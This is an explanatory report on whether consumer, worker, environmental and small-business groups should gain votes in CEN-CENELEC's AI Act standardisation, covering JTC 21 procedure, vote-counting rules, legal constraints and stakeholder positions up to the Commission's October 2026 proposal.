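# Voting rights for consumer, worker, environmental and small-business groups in European AI standardisation

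## Who writes the AI Act's standards, and who votes on them?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The Act states these duties in broad terms. For example, a provider must run a quality management system and design the product so that people can oversee it. Most of the technical detail comes from standards drafted by two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering). Their members are the national standards bodies and committees of 34 countries. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21.

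Four European groups represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small firms (SBS) in JTC 21's work. They can help draft a standard and comment on it, but only the national members can vote on it.

### What a harmonised standard does

Harmonised standards, like most standards, are voluntary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), usually called the Standardisation Regulation, defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonisation law, which sets common rules for the single market. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets those of the Act's requirements that the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Providers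 may ignore the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way, so most are likely to follow it.

The EU has split the work like this since 1985, with essential requirements in the law and technical details in standards. The European Commission set out how the arrangement works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first standardisation request in 2023, before the AI Act existed in final form, and an amended one in 2025. By the Commission's account, the 2025 request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act. Those articles deal with:

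- data governance (Article 10), technical documentation (11) and record-keeping (12)
- information for the organisations that use the system (13) and human oversight (14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15)
- the provider's quality management system (17)
- conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system complies (43).

That list leaves out Article 9, on risk management. This is probably a mistake, because the same reply includes a risk-management standard among the main ones for meeting the request.

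### One standard's route through JTC 21

EN 18286, on quality management systems, supports Article 17 and was the first AI Act standard to complete the standardisation process. An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission found that it used a different concept of risk and had a different objective. JTC 21 therefore wrote a European standard.

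JTC 21's Working Group 2 did the drafting, according to the catalogue entry from DIN (2026), the German standards body. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the common rulebook, national members appoint experts to working groups, where they serve in a personal capacity rather than as national delegates. They should still know their country's position, to lower the risk that the draft fails later. Organisations with observer status in the parent committee may also appoint experts, which is how the four groups can work on the text. Any expert can argue against a clause, and the group refers problems to the committee. Commission officials also attend. Seven follow JTC 21 as "European Counsellors", who explain the law and review drafts but do not write them.

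JTC 21 itself consists of national delegations, one per country, normally with no more than three delegates at a meeting. Under the principle of national delegation, each country gathers its interests at home, in a "mirror committee", and brings a single position to Europe. (DIN's committee on "Foundational standards and conformity" handled EN 18286 for Germany.) Each member must ensure that its delegation takes account of all the interests affected. Consumers and unions should therefore have had their say before a delegation arrives, but it is doubtful that they have. CEN-CENELEC's own *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* describes the expertise needed to represent societal interests and small firms nationally as "often weak or absent".

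The four groups have access to JTC 21's documents and attend its meetings as non-voting observers, normally with one person each. The chair, who also has no vote, decides when a draft is ready for ballot, and must first try for unanimity and then for consensus. If consensus fails, a majority of the national members can send the draft to ballot, and the committee must record any sustained opposition. The record must cover opposition from "partner organisations", which include the four groups, but their opposition cannot hold up the draft.

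The next stage is the enquiry. According to Longterm Wiki, EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to reach it, on 30 October 2025. An enquiry lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for the extension before it opens. All interested parties can comment through the national members, which also cast a first vote. JTC 21 then has to decide how to handle each comment. If the vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may skip the final ballot and go straight to publication. That shortcut is attractive because the programme is running late, and CEN and CENELEC took measures in 2025 to speed the programme up.

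Otherwise the draft goes to an eight-week formal vote, which cannot be extended. Members cannot attach conditions to a yes vote and must give reasons for a no vote. The text can now change only to correct obvious editorial errors or, in narrow circumstances, to make technical fixes that prevent a deficient standard. Other comments are held for the next review. The four groups can still comment, but anyone who wants different wording needs to have secured it earlier. If the vote is positive and nobody appeals, the Technical Board, on which each national member has a delegate, notes the approval. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

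An adopted standard has no special legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it. The Commission and the standards organisations together assess whether the text meets the request, and the Commission publishes the reference if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. For AI standards, the Commission relies on its AI Office and research centre, which work from a checklist. The criteria include whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. In a trial review of all the drafts in February 2025, officials found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission can decline to publish a reference, but it regards the technical content as the standards organisations' responsibility.

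The reference to EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Governments and the European Parliament, but not ANEC, ETUC, ECOS or SBS, can still file a formal objection to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

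### How CEN counts the national votes

Each national member of CEN casts one vote. A vote passes if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries that voted. Abstentions do not count.

For standards the Commission has requested, CEN runs both tests twice, and the results can differ. One count covers all 34 members, and the other covers only the 29 in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Norway and Iceland), which the rulebook calls "Blue-type" members.

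| All members | EEA members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | CEN adopts the standard, and all members must implement it |
| Fail | Pass | CEN adopts it; EEA members must implement it, as must any others that voted yes |
| Pass | Fail | The Technical Board discusses it; without consensus, the EEA members decide by weighted vote |
| Fail | Fail | The proposal falls |

Among all members, Türkiye has the largest population weight at 13.61%, followed by Germany (13.29%), the United Kingdom (11.02%), France (10.90%) and Italy (9.39%). Malta has 0.09% and Iceland 0.06%. The EEA count excludes Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which increases the weight of the large EU countries. If all 29 EEA members vote, Germany holds about 18.3% and France about 15.0%, based on the rulebook's population figures. Blocking a standard takes more than 35%, so Germany and France together fall just short but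 could block one with Austria. The other test requires only 16 yes votes out of 29, so a dozen small countries could not stop a standard by voting no.

A consumer or union federation therefore has to win influence over the ballot country by country, and the choice of country matters a good deal. In its part of CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, ETUC points out that voting runs through the national bodies and that it does not have 34 experts, one for each.

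CENELEC instead requires a simple majority of votes cast and 71% of weighted votes, with fixed weights from 29 for the largest countries down to 3 for Iceland and Malta. In a joint committee such as JTC 21, the rule depends on which organisation leads the item. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the standards seller iTeh, lists EN 18286 under CEN. This suggests that CEN's 55% and 65% thresholds apply, although a catalogue entry is only indirect evidence.

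### The four organisations and what they may do

ANEC, ETUC, ECOS and SBS are often called the Annex III organisations, after the annex to the Standardisation Regulation that sets the criteria they meet. The AI Act's own Annex III is unrelated and lists high-risk uses of AI. The Commission described the organisations' roles to the Ombudsman and gave the average yearly grants below. The grants fund work on all kinds of standards, and AI is a small part of that work.

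| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC, the European consumer voice in standardisation | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in all working groups; runs a task force on AI and consumers |
| ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness; active in several working groups |
| ECOS, the Environmental Coalition on Standards | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
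| SBS, Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |

Although SBS has no vote, it chairs Working Group 2, which drafts some of the most important texts. The group developed EN 18286 and is responsible for the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. As convenor, SBS is responsible for the group's proper conduct. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. How far such roles offset industry's weight in JTC 21 is disputed.

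Staffing limits how much the groups can use their access. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standardisation and roughly 14 to 17 experts in technical committees, and these people also cover subjects such as machinery, face masks and wind turbines. ETUC chooses its committees partly based on whether it can keep participating for several years.

The four organisations have fairly generous access. They may join any committee as observers and any working group as experts, whereas other partner organisations need the Technical Board's approval to observe a given committee. The four also see working documents and can comment during both the enquiry and the formal vote. ETUC says it is happy with this automatic entry, which the international standards body ISO does not offer.

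All four also have a right that ordinary experts lack, the right of opinion. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had it since 1 January 2017. The administrative boards of CEN and CENELEC extended it to SBS in June 2024, with effect from 2 September that year, according to a page on CEN's website dated February 2025. The corresponding page on CENELEC's website is out of date and names only the first three.

An opinion is a completed form, favourable or not favourable, which the organisation uploads to the balloting platform. Every national voter can see it while the ballot is open. This visibility is valuable because the 2026 rulebook otherwise prohibits members from circulating positions through the official IT tools while a document is out for vote. But the opinion does not count as a vote, and to change the wording, the organisation has to submit an ordinary comment. After a formal vote, JTC 21 would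 normally consider an unfavourable opinion at its next meeting, when the members have already voted. ETUC called the right "nice to have", with "limited teeth", and makes very little use of it.

### Could CEN and CENELEC simply grant votes?

For the decisions that count most, they could not. Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, an amendment of December 2022, added paragraph 2a to Article 10 of the Standardisation Regulation. It obliges each European standards organisation to ensure that certain decisions on requested standards "are taken exclusively by representatives of the national standardisation bodies". The paragraph lists:

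- accepting or refusing a standardisation request
- accepting the new work items needed to fulfil it
- adopting, revising and withdrawing the standards.

Counting a vote by ANEC towards the adoption of an AI standard would breach paragraph 2a, whatever CEN and CENELEC put in their own statutes, so the EU legislature would have to change the law first. The Commission proposed an overhaul of the standardisation system in October 2026. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the overhaul as a way to speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation. Paragraph 2a remains in force in the meantime.

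The paragraph does not apply to standards that the Commission never requested. Its list also omits the committee's decision that a draft is ready for enquiry, so CEN and CENELEC could probably let the four groups vote on that. The enquiry ballot is harder to open to them, because it can lead directly to publication and would then amount to adoption.

CEN and CENELEC could also count the groups' votes without letting them decide the outcome. Paragraph 2a applies "without prejudice to other advisory opinions", and the standards bodies already treat some of their own members in a similar way. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains that they introduced the double count to comply with the 2022 amendment. Türkiye and the United Kingdom still vote on requested standards, and their votes can force a discussion in the Technical Board, but the EEA members make the final decision. A separate, non-binding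 tally for the Annex III organisations would probably be lawful on the same reasoning, but it would add little to their right of opinion. The amendment also doesn't change national arrangements, so a national standards body can still give unions or consumer groups a stronger place in its mirror committee.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first AI Act standard at the end of July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The Commission had already told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

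The EU has since moved the deadline. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review calls it the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, come under the rules on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, reported that the date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028. Providers of stand-alone systems have about a year left, and most of the final decisions on the remaining standards are probably still to come.

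## What do the groups without a vote ask for, and would a vote help them?

None of the four groups asks outright for a vote in CEN or CENELEC in its main position papers from 2022 to early 2026. In 2024 they jointly requested a new status that explicitly excluded voting rights. ECOS has since gone furthest, suggesting a veto or binding opinions because it doubts that ordinary votes would be enough. ECOS is probably right, since four extra votes would decide only unusually close ballots.

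### How the demands developed

ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS, in *CEN and CENELEC’s governance review in support of inclusiveness* (2022), asked the two standards organisations for:

- an "associate membership", similar to a status that ANEC and ECOS once held in CEN
- a right to appeal, as a last resort, even against standards they had not worked on
- the right of opinion for SBS, which it has since gained
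- the right to chair technical committees or run their secretariats
- free or affordable entry to national committees, and checks that those committees are balanced.

ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS's *Annex III organisations comments on the CEN and CENELEC governance review* (2024) repeats the request for associate membership, this time with the words "without voting rights" in brackets. The groups thought being called associate members would help them in the international bodies ISO and IEC, where few people know what an Annex III organisation is. They were also defending access they already had, because the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC had started to hold "members only" sessions.

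At least two of the groups backed the 2022 amendment that now reserves the main decisions for national standards bodies. ETUC welcomed a stronger role for those bodies but insisted on balanced representation inside them, according to CEN and CENELEC's *ETUC's response to the European Commission's proposal to amend Regulation 1025/2012*. SBS supported the amendment's objectives and wanted more help for small firms at national level. At ETSI, the third European standards organisation, individual companies can vote in technical work, as SBS (2024) pointed out. Although the groups have no vote themselves, they probably preferred decisions by national bodies to company voting.

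Voting rights came up again in late 2025, when the Commission consulted on revising the Standardisation Regulation. Its questionnaire, which appears in ECOS's *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision*, asked how far respondents agreed with "voting rights" for the Annex III organisations. The groups' tick-box answers may show more support for voting rights than their written positions do.

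The table below lists the main requests that ANEC (2025), ETUC (2025) and SBS (2025) made in July 2025 and that ECOS made in the later consultation.

| Group | Main requests | Vote or similar power |
|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Secure EU funding; national schemes that let consumer groups take part; a permanent team in the Commission to assess standards | No request |
| ETUC | Funding; a call on national bodies to help unions join mirror committees and to report on it; no standards on workers' rights | No request for itself |
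| ECOS | Funding; free access to any body that drafts harmonised standards; a new decision-making model | Veto rights or binding opinions |
| SBS | Funding; compulsory national measures to help small firms take part | No request |

ECOS argues that industry experts so outnumber civil society that the system needs "alternative mechanisms to traditional voting rights". It says vetoes or binding opinions "should be considered", but doesn't specify at what stage or what a binding opinion would require. A veto would give companies a reason to negotiate early. It would also let an organisation stop a standard it had barely worked on, which is a concern for AI because ECOS mostly monitors JTC 21. A veto over adoption would conflict with paragraph 2a at least as clearly as a vote would.

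ETUC's *Additional remarks to Questionnaire regarding regulation 1025/2012* (2024) raised the possibility that member states' governments could take the final vote on harmonised standards, to make sure that the standards match the law. ETUC's July 2025 response does not repeat this suggestion, but asks for a clearer definition of the Commission's role in approving standards.

The requests had changed little by early 2026. ANEC still wanted amendments that "strengthen, rather than overhaul" the system, according to CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, ETUC criticised participation fees and ECOS asked for more environmental experts. According to the published summary, the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), neither mentioned a vote.

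### Why the groups want more influence

ANEC's best example from AI is bias. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required providers to examine their data for possible biases but did not define bias. ANEC and BEUC's *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) warns that the standards bodies would have to fill such gaps, and so would interpret fundamental rights. (BEUC is the European umbrella group for consumer organisations.) ANEC's first preference is that standards shouldn't define rights at all. ANEC would then need less influence over the drafting, but the bias example suggests that it will be hard to keep such definitions out of standards.

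ETUC goes further in trying to keep subjects out of standardisation. It thinks CEN and CENELEC work well for technical standards on products, such as protective gloves, but are unfit to settle social or ethical questions. Where drafting goes ahead anyway, it tries to change the text. In June 2025, JTC 21 held internal ballots on its drafts for risk management and quality management. ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June and sent Working Group 2 a joint set of comments, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The working group then had to work through many comments on both drafts. ETUC could therefore comment on the drafts without a vote while the wording could still change, though it's unclear how many of its comments were accepted.

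SBS has a more commercial reason. Small firms depend on harmonised standards because other ways of proving compliance often cost too much, so they suffer when a standard is late or when large companies write it to suit themselves. In 2024, SBS thought the Standardisation Regulation was fit for purpose and only needed proper implementation. By July 2025, it wanted the Regulation's list of optional national support measures expanded and made compulsory. One of those measures is free access to draft standards, which only 54% of national standards bodies provide.

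ECOS has the weakest link to AI. It wants standards to support EU environmental policy, and JTC 21 has published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI. But none of the AI Act articles in the standardisation request is mainly about the environment.

The four groups also disagree on some points. ETUC would let the Commission request harmonised standards from bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, if those bodies included unions and other societal groups. SBS urges extreme caution about this, because more drafting bodies would stretch its experts further. The groups would therefore be unlikely to always vote as a bloc.

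### What their allies ask for

ANEC and BEUC propose amending the Standardisation Regulation and renaming it the "Standardisation Governance Act". The Act would give the four groups a legal right to chair any technical body, to appeal at any stage and to submit opinions, but no right to vote. The Commission could also name further civil society organisations in a standardisation request, which would then get free access to the drafting.

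The most powerful part of the proposal is probably a "Standardisation Scrutiny Board" inside the Commission. The board would check how a standard was drafted as well as what it says, and could give a negative assessment if one company had too much influence on the discussions. A standard that failed for this reason might never get a presumption of conformity. Unlike four votes, that risk would give companies a strong incentive to keep the drafting balanced.

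The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considered how to widen participation in JTC 21 before the AI Act was final. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, explored three options for it:

- extending Annex III to more kinds of organisation, with more funding
- giving more EU grants to individual civil society experts, including those in national delegations
- creating or funding a central hub to support civil society groups.

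None of these is a vote. Galvagna also doubted that participation alone would settle the legal and political questions the Act leaves open, and suggested that the Commission consider writing common specifications for fundamental rights.

The European Disability Forum went further at the EESC hearing, arguing that the EU should stop outsourcing the standards it requests to the present system and give the work to an accountable body with balanced representation. It cited the US Access Board, which sets accessibility standards, as a model. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, takes part in JTC 21 as a liaison organisation, a status that also carries no vote.

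There is no obvious public record of any Member of the European Parliament (MEP) calling, before October 2026, for the four groups to get votes, although one may have done so in a debate or a written question. Parliament as a whole moved in the other direction on 22 November 2022, when it voted 626 to 4, with 5 abstentions, to adopt the amendment strengthening the national bodies (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2022). In May that year, ETUC (2022) had told Svenja Hahn, the MEP in charge of the file, that it did not question the existing standardisation system.

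### Does industry dominate JTC 21?

The claim that industry dominates JTC 21 rests largely on *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group looked at 143 JTC 21 members and found that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Microsoft and IBM each had four people. Civil society made up 9%, or about 13 people.

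The Commission cites a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of those counted. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a survey, probably the same one, in which Working Group 1 asked participants about their country, gender, past experience and the interest they represent.

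These counts conflict less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry, whereas a consultant filling in a questionnaire may well tick "independent". Reclassifying all 24 consultancies would cut industry's share from 55% to 38%, and reclassifying just seven would bring it below half. Which label is fairer depends on who pays the consultants, which neither count seems to show.

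Another weakness of the questionnaire is that people chose whether to answer it. The response rate does not appear to be public, so it's hard to know whether company experts were less likely to reply. For comparison, more than 160 people attended JTC 21's meeting in May 2025, in person or online. The Commission's "more than half" also combines very different people. An academic or a civil servant may have no commercial interest in a standard, but does not represent consumers or workers.

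According to Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, companies are the largest group and outnumber civil society by about four to one, but they are a majority only if consultants are counted with them. These figures don't measure how much drafting each person does, which may matter more.

Mirror committees matter more for the ballot because they decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the national group working on AI in France, 58% in the Netherlands and 50% in the United Kingdom. Three countries are a small sample, but a consumer group would be in the minority in any of them.

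### Would four extra votes change the result?

Under the existing 55% rule, 16 yes votes are enough if all 29 EEA members vote. The table shows which national results would change if the law let the four groups vote alongside the national members and the groups all voted the same way.

| Extra votes | Yes votes needed | Failed drafts that extra yes votes would save | Approved drafts that extra no votes would block |
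|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 30 | None | 16–13 |
| 2 | 18 of 31 | None | 16–13, 17–12 |
| 3 | 18 of 32 | 15–14 | 16–13, 17–12 |
| 4 | 19 of 33 | 15–14 | 16–13, 17–12, 18–11 |

Four votes would therefore be more useful for blocking a standard than for passing one, and they could block one only if at least 11 countries already opposed it. If each country voted independently with a 90% chance of voting yes, four no votes would change the result of the count in about one ballot in 16,000. If the chance were 75%, they would change it in about 8% of ballots. Some of those drafts would have failed on population anyway. These figures are only illustrative because countries influence one another, but the true figure is probably nearer the low end because JTC 21 seeks consensus before a ballot.

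Abstentions would give the groups more weight. If only 20 countries voted, four no votes could overturn a majority as large as 13–7.

The population test is harder to adapt, because an organisation has no population. The simplest solution is to give the groups a weight of zero in this test. Their votes could then never change the result for a draft that failed because large countries opposed it.

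Weighting the groups' votes by the number of people they represent makes little sense. ETUC reported 45 million members in 2022. Adding them to the EEA's population of roughly 455 million would give ETUC about 9% of the total, around half of Germany's share. But most of those members are already counted in their own countries' populations, and some live outside the EEA. ANEC could claim to represent everyone, since everyone is a consumer.

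Giving the groups a vote inside JTC 21 on whether a draft is ready for enquiry would be more useful, because the wording can still change at that point. This is probably lawful already. However, none of the groups' main papers singles out this option, and four votes among 38 would again change the result only when the vote is close.

National committees give some idea of how much influence a minority vote brings. Many give each participant one vote. ETUC's 2024 remarks describe two Dutch public bodies, the public health institute and the product safety authority, that sat on the national committee for tobacco standards. The tobacco industry held eight of the ten seats and repeatedly outvoted them, and they left in 2018. Trade unions paid to join the Belgian and German committees on cabin air quality between 2018 and 2022, and the aviation industry outvoted them too. ETUC chose these cases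 to support its argument, but a minority can expect to be outvoted when each participant has one vote.

### The limits before any ballot

To influence a text, a group needs people who can follow the drafting week by week. JTC 21 has five working groups, and ANEC and BEUC estimated that each can hold a couple of meetings a week, with drafts to read in between. They thought an organisation would easily need three full-time AI experts to follow the AI Act standards alone. Such experts are hard to find, because they must understand both AI and standardisation and be willing to represent civil society when companies also want to hire them.

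Companies can treat this work as an investment, since they must comply with the standards to sell their products. Unions and consumer groups earn nothing back from it. ETUC called the business model "pay to play" in its part of CEN-CENELEC's slides for committee officers. ANEC reported that its EU funding in 2025 was about €400,000 lower in real terms than in 2007, although its work had expanded. It said its resources made it "difficult (if not impossible)" to engage in JTC 21 as effectively as multinationals do.

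The better-funded groups have similar problems. The 71 experts SBS nominated in 2023 covered over 400 standardisation projects, but SBS has estimated that it would need to follow 700 to 800 to cover all the relevant requests and priority sectors. ECOS has the equivalent of 16 full-time staff working on standardisation and spent about €2.1 million on it in 2024, across all subjects. It has to apply for funding in advance, so when a committee overruns its schedule, ECOS may have no money left to send an expert. It worries that others could then use its absence to undo earlier agreements. The AI programme is already late, so any group in JTC 21 that depends on fixed-term funding faces the same risk.

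More money for national work would probably help the groups more than votes in Brussels. ANEC has made a small start with a grant from the European AI & Society Fund, a private funder. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force, set up in 2025, of nine consumer experts from eight countries. ANEC trained them in AI standardisation and wants them to become active in their national mirror committees. Their countries include Germany, Italy and Spain, which together have about 42% of the EEA's population. If consumer experts could persuade those three committees to vote no, they could block a standard on population alone. Four extra votes in Brussels could not do this, because they would carry no population weight. Persuading the committees would be hard, though, since industry holds most of the seats.

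## What do the standards bodies, industry and the Commission answer?

The standards bodies defend national delegation. They say consumers, workers and small firms should make their case in their own country, whose vote will then reflect it. Industry federations want to keep this system and speed it up, though their headline recommendations don't mention votes for stakeholder groups. The Commission's October 2026 proposal relies on stronger duties to involve these groups and probably leaves voting to the national bodies.

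### The case for national delegation

If consumer associations in every country joined their mirror committees and helped decide the national position, ANEC would have little need for its own vote.

CEN and CENELEC admit that the expertise to represent societal interests is often missing at national level. In the three national AI groups that Corporate Europe Observatory examined, corporate interests held at least half the seats. SBS reports "severe challenges" for small firms at both national and European level, but also a "strong improvement" at European level since the 2012 Regulation. It credits the improvement largely to the Regulation's Annex III. SBS benefits from Annex III and so has an interest in praising it, but if it is right, the improvement came mainly from direct access to European committees rather than from national delegation.

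CEN and CENELEC (2025) instead name lack of awareness and knowledge of the system as one of the biggest barriers to participation. Their remedies include Edu4standards, an EU-funded project to improve university teaching about standardisation. The project may help researchers who have never heard of JTC 21, but it does little for ETUC, which knows the system well and is short of staff.

The best test would be to count how many mirror committees have a consumer, union or environmental member. CEN already surveys its national members for its report on how it applies the Standardisation Regulation, so it could easily add this question.

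National delegation also guards against double counting. If a consumer association helps decide its country's vote and ANEC then votes as well, consumers are counted twice. This objection is fair where consumers' view prevails in the national mirror committee. But if they hold one seat in ten and the other nine members outvote them, the national vote doesn't reflect their view, and a vote by ANEC would count it for the first time. Companies can be counted twice even under national delegation, because a multinational with subsidiaries in several countries can join several mirror committees.

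Another argument is that giving ANEC and ETUC a vote could leave manufacturers working with two standards, one European and one international. Agreements signed in Vienna and Frankfurt let CEN work with ISO, and CENELEC with IEC, on shared texts. Orgalim's *From delay to delivery* (2025), a position paper from the federation of Europe's technology industries, reports that the vast majority of harmonised standards start from an existing standard or draft, very often an international one. The same national bodies vote in ISO and IEC, again with one vote per country, so a country can take the same position at both levels. ANEC and ETUC would vote only in Europe, where they might help to defeat a text that the same countries had approved in ISO.

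This argument is good for machinery or electrical equipment, but weaker for the AI Act. EN 18286 had already diverged from the international standard without stakeholder votes. CEN's separate count for EEA members also departs from the principle of one equal vote per country.

The strongest argument against giving ANEC, ETUC, ECOS and SBS a vote is probably that they could approve or block standards that others have to implement. When CEN adopts a European standard, its national members must implement it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, a duty the four groups do not have.

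### Does industry oppose votes for stakeholder groups?

Orgalim lists "stakeholder participation" among the principles that the revision must preserve. By this it means interested parties must be able to take part in developing standards. In its summary of recommendations, Orgalim neither supports nor opposes letting them vote.

Some of Orgalim's other proposals would limit what outsiders can do once drafting is over. It wants the Commission to withdraw a standard's legal effect only as a last resort, "rather than as a shortcut to participation in the standardisation process". It also warns that some stakeholders might deliberately obstruct a standard if they prefer common specifications written by the Commission. Orgalim doesn't apply this warning to ECOS's idea of a veto, but a veto would create the same risk, since an organisation could block a standard in the hope that the Commission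 would write something stricter.

Orgalim supports more open access to other standards developers, saying they should have no entry barriers, such as membership fees, if the EU uses their work. Applying the same rule to national mirror committees would remove one of ETUC's main complaints.

German industry generally supports the existing framework. BDI, the country's main industry federation, wants to preserve the framework's strengths and make targeted changes (*Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation*, 2025). VDMA, the machinery association, supports a revision that keeps the system "efficient, inclusive, and internationally aligned" (*Securing Europe's Competitive Edge on the International Market*, 2025). Both positions are compatible with stakeholder votes, but "inclusive" could equally describe better funding or free seats on mirror committees.

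BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, published its answer to the Commission's consultation as *Proposal for a revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025). The questionnaire included a question on voting rights, so tick-box answers like this one are better evidence of industry's view than general praise for the system.

Industry may have said little about votes because the four groups had not asked for them in their main papers, and because federations had more pressing issues to argue about, especially delays and common specifications.

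### ETSI lets companies vote

At ETSI, which covers telecoms and related technologies, companies, public bodies and associations can join directly and vote in technical work. This includes consumer and union organisations that become full members, so there is no practical obstacle to counting their votes.

However, ETSI also shows how direct voting can favour industry. In ETSI's weighted votes, a member's weight depends on its financial contribution, which for companies rises with turnover. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent whole groups of stakeholders. The amendment adopted later that year to strengthen the national bodies also applies to ETSI.

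If CEN copied ETSI's model in full, the four groups would gain votes, but so would hundreds of companies. The groups would need a version that admits only the Annex III organisations, and ETSI offers no precedent for that.

### Would more votes slow the standards down?

Speed is the main concern behind the reform. The Commission counts delays in standard-setting among its "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Orgalim cites an average of 6.1 years from when a standardisation request is drafted to when the standard appears in the Official Journal.

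Extra voters would add almost no time, because a ballot stays open for a fixed number of weeks however many organisations take part. Ballots are also a small part of the total. Orgalim would cut the vote on a new project from 8 weeks to 4, the enquiry from 12 to 8 and the formal vote from 8 to 4. These cuts would save at most 12 weeks, less than 4% of the 6.1-year total. Orgalim says drafting takes only about half of the total time. The other half goes on preparing the request and citing the finished standard, where the Commission has a central role.

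Extra votes would cause a real delay only if they defeated a draft that would otherwise have passed, which would be rare with four votes. A veto could cause long delays.

Shorter ballots, however, would make it harder for the four groups to take part. An 8-week enquiry would give ETUC a third less time to find an expert, consult its members and write comments. A large company with several people in JTC 21 would cope more easily.

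CEN and CENELEC faced the same trade-off in October 2025, when they adopted exceptional measures for the late AI standards. One allows a standard to be published after a positive enquiry without a formal vote. The other gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work, who would finish them before returning them to the working groups. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely for most of them.

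The ordinary rules already let drafts without technical changes skip the final vote, so how much the first measure adds depends on whether it also covers drafts with technical changes. If it does, the national members might never vote on the final wording, and the four groups would lose their last chance to attach an opinion to it. The dates for EN 18286 are consistent with either holding or skipping the vote, because nearly six months passed between the end of a 12-week enquiry and adoption, enough time for an eight-week vote.

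The small drafting group is probably the bigger problem for the four organisations. Drawing its members from "already active" experts favours organisations that can pay someone to attend every week. The working groups still see the text afterwards, but are under pressure to accept it quickly.

### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, the Commission published its proposal for a new Regulation to repeal the 2012 one. It says it wants to preserve the system's "core strengths" as a public-private partnership. EUbusiness reported that the Commission estimates its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to the EESC, Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told an EESC hearing in March 2026 that the revision was a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic strategy.

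The Commission's published summary does not mention votes for the Annex III organisations. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) includes a joint reaction from SBS, SMEunited (an association of small businesses and crafts) and the European Builders Confederation (EBC), which say that the framework for stakeholder inclusiveness is "broadly upheld". They would be unlikely to describe it that way if SBS were about to gain a vote, so the proposal probably still leaves the adoption of requested standards to the national bodies.

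The proposal at least partly includes some of what the four groups asked for. The details on other standards developers and on the Centre of Excellence come from *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ.

| Earlier request | What the proposal offers |
|---|---|
| National schemes or compulsory measures to help weaker groups take part (ANEC, SBS) | Stronger duties on national and European standards bodies to ensure effective participation |
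| Free access to drafts (SBS) | Free access to finished standards that support EU law |
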